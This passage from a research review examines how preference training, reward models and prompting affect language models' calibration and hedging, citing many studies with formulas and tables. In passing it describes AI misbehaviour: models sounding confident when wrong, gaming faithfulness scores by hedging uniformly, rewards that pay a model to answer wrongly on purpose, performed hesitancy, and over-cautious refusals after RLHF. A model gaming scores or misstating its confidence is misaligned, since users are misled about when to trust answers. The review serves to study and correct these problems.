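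Asking for many alternatives can have the opposite effect. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that one could have predicted it. They had people list either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. People who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but listing ten increased it. People apparently took the difficulty of thinking of ten alternatives as a sign that the event could hardly have gone any other way.

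This inference has some basis, because good objections to a right answer should be harder to find than good objections to a wrong one. But when people must list ten objections, the task is hard for almost any question, so the difficulty is no longer much evidence of whether the answer is right. The volunteers in the 1980 experiment, who wrote as many reasons as they could find, averaged about three per question.

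### Training forecasters and showing them other views

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and used trivia or invented people. Chang and colleagues (2016) tested whether training improved real forecasts over the four years of the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters randomly assigned to a training module of less than an hour had Brier scores 6% to 11% better than those of untrained forecasters. That is a worthwhile improvement for an hour's work, and it is more impressive than a better score on a quiz taken minutes later because it lasted through a whole year of forecasts.

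However, it is weak evidence for multi-perspective reasoning in particular, because considering other perspectives was only one of the module's ten guidelines, and Chang and colleagues did not test the guidelines separately.

In an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Chen (2023) isolated the effect of seeing other views. In the experiment, 518 members of the public made forecasts about topics such as carbon dioxide levels and US poverty. Each then read forecasts and reasons from five supposed teammates and could revise their own forecasts. The teammates' answers were adapted from real experts' answers to be either similar or diverse. Diverse views made no significant difference to the accuracy of the one-year forecasts, and people who saw similar views revised their forecasts more often. This may be because people see agreement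 among five teammates as a good reason to change their minds, but are unsure which way to move when the teammates disagree.

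## How preference training changes a model's confidence

Developers also change a model's confidence through preference training, often without intending to. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to write the kind they choose. Developers could use the same method to get more balanced and hedged answers, but the results so far are discouraging. A model's token probabilities are usually less well calibrated after this training, and the reward models used in it tend to score confident wording higher even when the answer is wrong.

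### How RLHF works

A language model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token of a large body of text. Developers usually train it next on example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then apply RLHF. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, describe RLHF in three steps:

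1. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. The developer trains a reward model, which gives each answer y a score r(y), to predict the raters' choices.
3. The developer trains the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

The second step uses the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability that raters prefer answer y to answer y′:

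P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′)))

When two answers have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly between them. When one answer leads by 1.39 points, it predicts that 80% of raters will choose that answer. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true, so truth affects the scores only to the extent that it affects the raters' choices.

In the third step, the language model's probabilities π should maximise

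average r(y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL is a standard measure of how far π has moved from the starting model's probabilities π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best solution gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β). For two answers, if a share p of raters prefers the first, this means

new odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to the 10th power or higher. If 80% of raters prefer one of two answers and the starting model gives both equally often, training at β = 0.1 turns the raters' 4-to-1 odds into 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, so the trained model gives the preferred answer 99.9999% of the time.

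### Why token probabilities stop matching accuracy

Suppose a base model gives 70% to its favoured answer on many two-choice questions and is right on 70% of them. Raters choose the favoured answer over the other 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the model's confidence in that answer from 70% to 99.3%. The model still gets 70% of the questions right, so its ECE rises from 0 to about 0.29.

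This concentration can be useful, because a model that chose its answers at random according to a 70/30 belief would give the worse answer 30% of the time, and most users would rather always get the better one. But after preference training, the token probability mostly reflects how strongly training favoured an answer, and it no longer estimates the chance that the answer is right.

Unlike preference training, training on ordinary text usually penalizes a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. This penalty is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a model does best by matching the true frequencies. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses this difference to explain why, among three models from one lineage, the base model Mistral-7B and a version with only SFT, both trained with a proper rule, were better calibrated than a version also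 trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model and has the same theoretical optimum as RLHF.

Preference training could in principle leave discrimination unchanged. If raters favoured the model's first choice at the same rate on every two-choice question, training would raise the probabilities of all those choices but keep their order, and a lookup table could restore calibration. But if raters' preferences vary for reasons unrelated to truth, such as tone, the order changes too and discrimination is likely to worsen.

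Slocum and colleagues tested their explanation by splitting the drift penalty into two parts to reward variety separately. They trained versions of Mistral-7B and measured calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks: TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Ordinary DPO made the model less calibrated than it was before training. With more weight on variety, the trained models were better calibrated than the starting model and about as accurate as the DPO model. This is good evidence that the optimisation itself causes much of the overconfidence. In theory, though, the extra weight doesn't change how the model ranks the answers to any one question, so the improvement is probably more like recalibration than new knowledge about which answers are right.

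*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces mode collapse to a more basic cause, the aim of maximising average reward. If one answer earns 1.0 and another 0.9, a model without a drift penalty earns the highest average reward by always giving the first. The two accounts are compatible because a weak penalty only slightly reduces this tendency.

The formula also predicts less concentration when raters are closer to evenly split. If raters split 55/45 and the model again starts out indifferent, it ends up putting 88% of its probability on the majority's choice at β = 0.1. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) found this pattern on questions of value. At most of the strengths tested, RLHF made models adopt one default view almost every time, but the effect was weaker when the reward model was trained on raters who split 55/45. The same mechanism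 applies to questions of fact.

### Early evidence from GPT-4 and its contemporaries

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with two calibration plots. For part of MMLU, OpenAI grouped the answer options A to D by the probability GPT-4 gave them and plotted how often the options in each group were correct. The base model's points lay close to the diagonal, where confidence equals accuracy. After post-training, which included RLHF, the points were much further from it. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams, so the model had not simply lost knowledge. OpenAI disclosed too little about the training to show which step was responsible.

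The plots show internal confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied verbalized confidence. They asked models to rate their answers from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They tested two models before and after preference training, one trained with DPO and the other with PPO, the most common algorithm for the third step of RLHF. Both models gave a range of ratings before training and mostly high ratings afterward.

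To find out why, they added confidence ratings to answers from a benchmark for reward models, showing each answer once with a high rating (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the version with the high rating better, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. When the rejected answer had a high rating and the better answer a low one, the reward models picked the rejected answer much more often than they did without ratings.

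It is less clear how much harm this bias does in training. Leng and colleagues say that standard PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, ECE fell in nine of twelve comparisons across six benchmarks and two prompting methods. One reason is that accuracy rose while confidence was already near its maximum. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, step-by-step accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE, so it rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%. AUROC rose in six of the twelve comparisons, fell in the other six, and never reached 0.7.

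### Reward models penalise hedges

Reward models also respond to wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, varying how the replies began. Plain openings averaged a score of 4.03, openings that stressed certainty 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" −1.86. Given the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time.

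The raters' preference against hedging was much weaker than the reward model's. In the datasets behind the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. When only one text in a pair was hedged, raters chose it 9% less often than the plain one. The short test replies were unlike most of the training data, which may explain part of the difference between the raters and the reward model. Still, the comparison suggests that a reward model can turn a mild preference into a very strong one, even before the third step of RLHF amplifies it.

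Some preference against hedged answers would also be reasonable. When Zhou and colleagues tested nine models from 2023 on MMLU, 32% of hedged answers were correct, compared with 53% of answers that stressed certainty. Raters who preferred correct answers would therefore reject hedged ones more often. The comparison of chosen and rejected texts doesn't control for correctness, so it can't show how much of the difference is a bias against hedging itself.

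Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did control for correctness. They tested five reward models, including the leader on a current benchmark, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A reward model that can tell right answers from wrong ones should, they argue, rank the four possible combinations like this:

right and direct ≥ right and hedged ≥ wrong and hedged ≥ wrong and direct

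All five reward models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of the intended order. Hedging only the right answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average.

The same reward models were biased about length, but in different directions. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised them, perhaps because their developers had overcorrected for the first bias. This complicates any attempt to train for multi-perspective reasoning, since answers that discuss alternatives tend to be longer. A reward model could encourage or discourage them because of their length rather than their arguments.

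### What raters may be rewarding

Research on human advisers suggests why raters might prefer confident answers. In *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, Price and Stone (2004) found that people tended to prefer an adviser who gave extreme probabilities to one who was better calibrated, apparently because they took confidence as a sign of knowledge. That inference is reasonable if confident advisers usually know more, but a model can learn to sound confident without knowing more.

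Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, found that people judged advisers who said they were "not sure" less favourably, but did not dislike advisers who gave a probability or a range. Raters may therefore object more to sounding unsure than to uncertainty itself. If so, a model that wrote "about 70%" might lose less approval than one that wrote "I'm not sure, but perhaps". The reward models that Leng and colleagues tested don't seem to reflect this distinction, since they also gave lower scores to responses with low numerical confidence. But the models' training data rarely contained confidence ratings, so these scores may have been extrapolated from raters' reactions to confidence expressed in words.

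People also treat the absence of a hedge as confidence. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the start of an AI system's answers about obscure capitals and had them decide whether to rely on each answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that stressed certainty. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model can therefore benefit from a preference for confidence just by leaving out words like "perhaps", without ever writing "I'm certain".

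When people can't check an answer, they may also fail to discount a model's overconfidence. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave people and five models yes-or-no reasoning questions. The models overestimated their accuracy by 20 to 60 percentage points, and the people by about 4. Seeing a model's answer made people 5.6 to 7 points more accurate, but it also raised their overconfidence by 4.2 points, or by 7.6 if they saw the model's stated confidence too. These people were not training a model, but if raters react similarly, they will often approve of a confident wrong answer.

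Preference training can also make a model sound less confident. OpenAI reported in 2023 that after RLHF its models could be overly cautious on harmless requests, refusing them or "excessively hedging". It attributed some unwanted behaviour to vague instructions to raters. Claude Opus 4.6, which was underconfident in recent tests, may have had training that favoured caution.

### Base models compared with their tuned versions

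Developers of closed models seldom release the base versions, so most direct comparisons use open models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested six base models and their tuned versions on MMLU and measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer letters. The table compares each base model with its tuned version in the chat format the public normally uses.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
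|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8% → 69.1% | 0.066 → 0.167 | 0.171 → 0.201 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0% → 79.3% | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.123 → 0.143 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7% → 73.0% | 0.043 → 0.242 | 0.171 → 0.246 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4% → 83.2% | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.114 → 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5% → 58.1% | 0.062 → 0.421 | 0.197 → 0.416 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0% → 74.5% | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.142 → 0.245 |

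Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. The tuned Gemma 3 (4B) scored almost the same as if it had given 100% confidence to every answer it chose. The tuning itself added 0.131 to ECE on average, and the chat format added another 0.027. The study does not report AUROC, so it's unclear whether the tuned models also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions on three benchmarks. Tuning worsened the ECE of token probabilities in all nine comparisons but improved the ECE of stated confidence in six. For example, the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 (8B) both answered 82.2% of easy science questions correctly, but average stated confidence was 49.2% for the base model and 90.4% for the tuned model. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.330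 to 0.085 because the model went from underconfident to slightly overconfident. This is the reverse of surface diffidence, since a general rise in stated confidence improved calibration with no gain in accuracy and no evidence that the model had become better at identifying its wrong answers.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that verbalized confidence also got worse, but they asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A habit of stating high numbers worsens measured calibration much more in that test than when the model rates only the answer it chose.

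Tuning in one language can affect confidence in others. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, trained three models on example answers and tested them on two benchmarks covering 29 and 42 languages. In Yoruba, which did not appear in the training examples, confidence rose but accuracy stayed the same. In the worst case, the ECE of Gemma 2 (2B), averaged over 42 languages, rose from 0.051 to 0.317, while accuracy rose only from 32.6% to 37.2%. Mistral-7B was an exception on the 29-language benchmark, where its ECE improved slightly and its accuracy rose.

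Huang and colleagues used only SFT, so preference training can't be the sole cause of overconfidence in tuned models. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training examples, which doesn't guarantee calibration on different questions or in other languages. Huang and colleagues largely solved the problem with label smoothing, which trains the model as if each correct token were slightly less than certain. In the worst case above, it reduced ECE to 0.044 with almost no loss of accuracy. Studies that compare only a base model with a finished chat model can't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that the whole process damages calibration because developers optimise accuracy and don't measure calibration.

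Tuning may also make agreement across repeated samples a less useful measure of confidence. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the RLHF-tuned chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to question phrasing than the base version. Someone who asks a chat model an identically worded question ten times may therefore get ten matching answers and miss uncertainty that rephrasing would reveal.

### Higher confidence in a model's own answers

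In chat, a model usually rates an answer that it has just given. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this affects its confidence by placing the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's and asking the model how likely it was to be right. Across the six open models, average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn. The difference was 15.8 points when they measured the probability of the token "true", 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". For GPT-5.2, the differences were 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points.

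A model's confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%. The total was between 135% and 243%, depending on the measure, when the options came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they came from the model. The increase was uneven. In one large group of wrong answers, models gave close to 0% confidence to the user's version but up to 60% to their own, so some of the lost information was about which answers were wrong.

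Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, would lead to higher confidence in the user's answers, so this result may seem to conflict with it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence for it. A simple remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's before asking for a probability. This needs no retraining and reduced ECE on MMLU by 0.098 to 0.261 on average, depending on the measure. The bias is also a reason for caution about multi-perspective reasoning, because a model that discusses three possible answers has written all three and may be too confident in each.

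### Why rewarding hedges can't teach discrimination

A developer could try to cancel the bias against hedging by adding a bonus for hedged answers. If the bonus is the same for right and wrong answers, the model gains equally from hedging on every question, so without a drift penalty the best policy is to hedge everywhere.

The penalty reduces this problem but does not remove it. In the optimal solution, a fixed bonus b multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(b/β) on every question. Suppose a starting model hedges on 40% of the questions it gets wrong and 10% of those it gets right. The table shows what happens at β = 0.1 if the answers themselves stay the same. AUROC here treats an unhedged answer as more confident than a hedged one.

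| Bonus for hedging | Hedges on wrong answers | Hedges on right answers | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 (a penalty) | 3% | 1% | 0.51 |
| 0 | 40% | 10% | 0.65 |
| 0.13 | 71% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 93% | 69% | 0.62 |
| 1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.50 |

Penalizing hedges, as current reward models do, destroys nearly all the information they carry, and so does a large bonus. A small bonus helps because the starting model was already more inclined to hedge when it was wrong but often didn't. No fixed bonus changes how questions rank by the model's inclination to hedge on them, so a bonus can reveal more of the model's existing ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, up to a point, but can't improve it. If the starting model hedged equally often on right and wrong answers, AUROC would stay at 0.50 whatever the bonus.

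To teach discrimination, the reward must depend on correctness. Suppose hedging earns g points on a wrong answer and costs c points on a right one. If the model's chance of being right is q, the expected gain from hedging is

g(1 − q) − cq

which is positive only when q is below g/(g + c). With g equal to c, it pays to hedge when the answer is more likely wrong than right. The model can now earn more by learning to recognise its likely mistakes. Proper scoring rules extend the idea to exact probabilities, although *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns that some combined rewards pay a model to answer wrongly on purpose and state low confidence.

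Human raters could supply such a reward if they knew which answers were right. If they only guess, they reward hedging equally, on average, on right and wrong answers, so the model can't learn from them when to hedge. The forecasting tournament is a worrying precedent because its raters' scores for rationales barely correlated with forecast accuracy. Raters who can look up an answer or run code should do much better.

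Reward models may already contain some of the information needed for calibration. In the five models that Fein and colleagues tested, a bias against hedging had hidden a signal that varied with correctness. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedged wording and removed it. All five models then scored direct answers higher on questions where they had ranked the right answer first, and hedged answers higher where they had ranked a wrong one first.

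Leng and colleagues added a similar signal to training. Their modified PPO rewards high stated confidence when the reward model scores an answer above its recent average, and low confidence when the score is below it. On CommonsenseQA, this cut Llama3-8B's ECE from 0.173 with standard PPO to 0.046, but AUROC barely changed (0.582 to 0.584), so nearly all of the improvement came from a general drop in confidence. With Mistral-7B reasoning step by step on science questions, AUROC rose from 0.579 to 0.695. A reward that varies with correctness, even approximately, can improve discrimination, but does not always do so.

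### Whether writing alternatives could help indirectly

The argument against a fixed bonus assumes that the model adds a hedge to an answer it would have given anyway. But writing out a rival answer and the evidence for it can change the model's final answer or its confidence, because a language model generates each token from the text before it. A reward that ignored correctness might therefore still improve discrimination, if the model found better objections to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

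This is a serious reply, but the reward would be no higher for real objections than for token ones. A model could earn the same bonus by listing two stock alternatives and dismissing them in the same words every time, which is easier to learn. More varied writing would not settle the matter either. Proskurina and colleagues sampled five rationales for each answer and found that tuning made them more alike in every comparison, but changes in variety were not consistently associated with changes in calibration. Their measures counted shared wording, and the model wrote each rationale to defend an answer it had already chosen, so the results are weak evidence about real alternatives.

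A training experiment could test the reply directly. Researchers would train two copies of the same model, rewarding the first for setting out alternatives, whether or not its answer was right, and the second for equally long answers with as many hedges but only one line of argument. If the reply is right, the first copy should have higher AUROC and resolution on new questions, including when the researchers compare right and wrong answers to the same question. A lower ECE alone would not be enough to support the reply.

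The researchers could also edit the alternatives before the model states its confidence. If they replace a strong rival answer with an irrelevant one of the same length, confidence in the original answer should rise. If confidence stays the same, the model is probably not basing it on the alternatives.

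## Whether hedged and balanced wording tracks what a model knows

Most people who use a language model never ask it for a probability. They judge how far to trust an answer from words like "probably", which help only if they vary with the chance that the answer is wrong. In tests from 2025 and 2026, models' hedges gave little information about that chance by default, and more when the models were prompted to hedge where they were unsure. Developers also train models to treat opposing political views fairly, but the scores they publish for this do not measure calibration.

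### How researchers test a hedge

A hedge is faithful if it matches the model's internal confidence. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested this on 16 models and ten sets of questions, in four steps:

1. The model answers a question, and a second model splits the answer into separate claims.
2. The second model scores each claim's decisiveness from 0 to 1, according to how sure the wording sounds.
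3. The first model answers the question 20 more times. Its internal confidence in a claim is the share of these answers that support it.
4. The researchers compare the two numbers claim by claim:

Faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

Suppose a model is asked repeatedly for the capital of Australia and the birth year of a little-known painter. It gives the same capital in 95% of samples, but the same birth year in only 40%. The table shows scores for three ways of wording these answers, assuming that "possibly" has a decisiveness of 0.40, "probably" 0.70 and "almost certainly" 0.95.

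| Wording | Gap for the capital | Gap for the birth year | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedge on either answer | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| "Probably" on both | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.725 |
| "Almost certainly" and "possibly" | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Using "probably" for both of two answers gets a better calibration score than hedging neither, but only because the wording expresses less extreme confidence. In both cases, the reader can't tell which answer to check.

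The same problem affects the averages that researchers report. They usually give every level of internal confidence equal weight, so that a test full of easy questions doesn't favour models that always sound sure. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the best current models at 0.5 to 0.7 on this average. But if a model's wording always has the same decisiveness d, whatever its confidence, its expected score is

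1 − (d² + (1 − d)²)/2

The score is 0.5 for a model that never hedges and 0.75 for a model that words every answer as a 50/50 guess. A model can therefore raise its score from 0.5 to 0.75 just by sounding unsure, and only a score clearly above 0.75 would rule out that explanation.

### What MetaFaith gained by prompting

The 16 models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when they were not told to express uncertainty. They often wrote no hedges, even when their repeated answers to the same question disagreed widely. Liu, Yona and colleagues then added one of four short instructions to express uncertainty. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62 with the best instruction for each set of questions, and the exact wording of the instruction mattered little. Average decisiveness and average confidence were significantly positively correlated across datasets in only two of the 16 models.

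MetaFaith is a method in which a language model drafts a system prompt telling the tested model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. The most effective version also gives examples of hedges. Across all the datasets, this raised a model's average score by up to 0.30 over no instruction and 0.24 over a simple instruction, and largely preserved accuracy. The researchers also tried the prompts with the examples of hedges but without the statement that the model is good at sensing its uncertainty. The table shows scores on PopQA, a set of factual questions, with ranges covering prompts drafted by two models.

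| Model | Simple instruction | Examples of hedges only | Full MetaFaith prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

The examples alone produced between half and four fifths of the gain. None of the scores exceeds 0.75, which a model could earn by hedging uniformly. Liu, Yona and colleagues judged MetaFaith mainly by this score and by accuracy. Their results therefore don't show whether the models learned to hedge in the right places or just hedged more.

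A later study gives some reason to suspect the latter. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculated a model's average internal confidence when it used each hedge, then measured how much these averages varied between hedges. When they gave four models a MetaFaith-type prompt, the spread shrank in all four. In Llama 3.1 (8B), for example, it fell from 29% of the mean to 13%. The choice of hedge therefore indicated less about a model's internal confidence after the prompt. This isn't conclusive, because a model that learns several new phrases with similar meanings would also show a smaller spread.

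Liu, Yona and colleagues also report that some methods for matching confidence to accuracy made wording much less faithful. With one method, SAR, which estimates uncertainty from the most relevant tokens, scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.17. These scores are hard to interpret because even the worst possible wording scores at least 0.2 if a model's answers cover every level of confidence. Much of the drop may therefore come from confidence estimates bunched into a narrow range rather than from a change in the wording.

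### Whether hedges separate right answers from wrong ones

A more useful test for readers turns each hedge into a number and scores it against the truth, as one would score a stated probability. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) did this with 10,000 hedged sentences from four models. Five online workers rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded, and the researchers trained a small program to predict the ratings. On new sentences, the program's typical error was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when it was asked to rate them directly.

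That precision is partly an artifact of how Tao and colleagues filtered their ratings. They kept only ratings close to the average for each intended level of confidence, which left 12,762 of 50,000. This removed ratings from careless workers, but probably also from careful ones who read the words differently. They acknowledge that either 30% or 70% would be a reasonable reading of "I believe the answer is apple". Their program predicts an average reader's interpretation well, but an individual reader may interpret the same sentence quite differently.

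They used the program to score ten models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Each model answered once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. The table shows four of the ten.

| Model | ECE of wording, plain → told to hedge | AUROC of wording, plain → told to hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.542 → 0.196 | 0.616 → 0.818 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.484 → 0.342 | 0.759 → 0.808 |
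| GPT-5 | 0.471 → 0.467 | 0.504 → 0.528 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.578 → 0.431 | 0.497 → 0.573 |

Both measures improved in all ten models. Since a uniform increase in hedging would not have raised AUROC, the instruction must have brought out some information about which answers were wrong. The improvement was large for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5's wording remained almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Some of the information came from refusals, because AUROC here counts "I don't know" as zero confidence. Some may only have reflected which questions were hard.

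Tao and colleagues also trained Qwen3 (8B) to hedge without being told to. For 200 questions, they measured how much the model's repeated answers agreed, then trained it on sentences that expressed a matching level of confidence. On Natural Questions, which was not used in this training, the AUROC of the model's wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The gains were smaller on SimpleQA, where AUROC rose from 0.48 to 0.58 and ECE fell from 0.78 to 0.76. Unlike a fixed bonus for hedging, this training ties hedging to how consistently the model answers each question.

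### Whether a hedge keeps its meaning across topics

A model's hedges could be informative even if it used them differently from how people do. If its answers with "perhaps" were right 90% of the time on every subject, users could learn this, or a developer could build a table to convert its hedges into probabilities.

Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested how well such tables work. They recorded how often each of seven models was right when it used a given hedge, on seven datasets that included law, medicine and school mathematics. A table built on one dataset predicted accuracy on new questions from the same dataset with an average ECE of 0.08. On a different dataset the ECE was 0.18, slightly worse than the 0.17 from asking the model to state its confidence as a number.

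The order of the hedges, ranked by accuracy, also changed between datasets. The rank correlation averaged only 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. "Fairly certain" could therefore go with better answers than "possibly" in medicine but not in law. The accuracy of answers with a given hedge depended mostly on the difficulty of the dataset, so "possibly" indicated a different level of accuracy on easy questions than on hard ones. More accurate models were more consistent, and GPT-4o's error rose only from 0.09 to 0.12 when the topic changed.

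Liu and Cohan asked the same question about internal confidence, using 13 newer models and 11 datasets. Their predictions of a model's confidence from its hedge were off by 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and by 0.12 to 0.29 on others. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as one of the phrases, and on that count the order of the hedges was much more stable than in the 2025 study, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for most models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 (32B), though it held steady for the much smaller Qwen3 (1.7B). For most of these models, a reader can learn more from whether there is a hedge than from which hedge it is.

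Stability alone can also be misleading. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro had among the smallest errors on new datasets, but the internal confidence behind their hedges also varied least from one phrase to another. Hedges that all mean nearly the same thing can easily keep their meanings from one dataset to the next.

### How far to trust the estimates of internal confidence

All the faithfulness scores depend on the reasonable but imperfect assumption that a model is confident in an answer if it keeps giving it. Tao and colleagues also tested how well agreement across repeated samples predicts whether an answer is right. For eight models on SimpleQA, AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.82 and ECE from 0.22 to 0.60. Agreement helps separate right answers from wrong ones, but models also repeat many wrong answers. If a model always gives the same wrong date, stating it without a hedge counts as faithful,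 even though a hedge would serve the reader better.

The results also depend on how internal confidence is estimated. In early experiments, Liu, Yona and colleagues tried other measures, found that they matched the models' wording poorly, and left them out of the main study. Using the measure that fits best makes models look more faithful than they might otherwise. The researchers also generated their 20 comparison answers by beam search, which looks for the most probable wordings instead of drawing answers at random, so the share that agree only approximates how often the model would give that answer.

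The second model's decisiveness scores are also imprecise. They correlated with people's ratings at 0.67 for short answers and 0.68 for longer texts, so they account for a little under half of the variation in those ratings. Since both sides of the comparison contain this much error, even a perfectly faithful model would score below 1. The 2025 study of hedges across topics avoids these problems by comparing hedges directly with accuracy, but it can't show whether a bad hedge reflects poor wording or poor self-knowledge.

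### Model hedging and human hedging

Models hedge too little in some kinds of writing and perhaps too much in others. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify the sources of passages from news articles. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but used hedges such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and it never declined to answer. Ulmer and colleagues also analysed five commercial models and found that hedging depended heavily on the subject and the conversation. Some models' choice of strong or weak wording matched the correctness of their answers perfectly, while others tended to use stronger wording when they were wrong.

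Essays show a different pattern. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 argumentative texts by human experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four recent models. It distinguishes genuine markers of uncertainty, which tie a claim to evidence or limit its scope, from "performed hesitancy", which sounds uncertain but does neither. "Some studies suggest that sleep loss may impair memory for facts" contains genuine markers. Calling an issue complex without saying what is unknown is performed hesitancy.

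| Measure | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Texts that leave the question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

The models used about as many genuine markers as people did, but twice as much performed hesitancy. Bakhshi combines these counts with rhetorical devices, such as lists of three and rhetorical questions, into a measure of how far a text's style outruns its grounding:

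divergence = (devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence) / (genuine markers per sentence + 1)

Models averaged 0.017 on this measure, experts 0.009 and non-experts 0.012. Under the formula, a text without performed hesitancy scores zero, however grand its style. One of Bakhshi's own examples of overclaiming begins "Without question" and calls the effects of sleep loss "nothing short of profound". It appears to contain no performed hesitancy, so the measure would miss it.

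The study has other limitations. The prompt told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and to "engage honestly with uncertainty", while the human writers had no such instructions. Bakhshi thinks these instructions probably reduced performed hesitancy, but they could just as easily have produced it. A language model did the labelling, with no full check against human coders. The study did not score whether the essays' claims were true or measure the models' internal confidence, so it is evidence about style. It does support the worry that models can learn to sound uncertain independently of whether they are uncertain.

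People tend to hedge more when the consequences are serious, but models may respond to high stakes less helpfully. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), Jackson and colleagues found that models were less likely to explain a probability when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, when a clear explanation might matter most.

### How developers train and test for political balance

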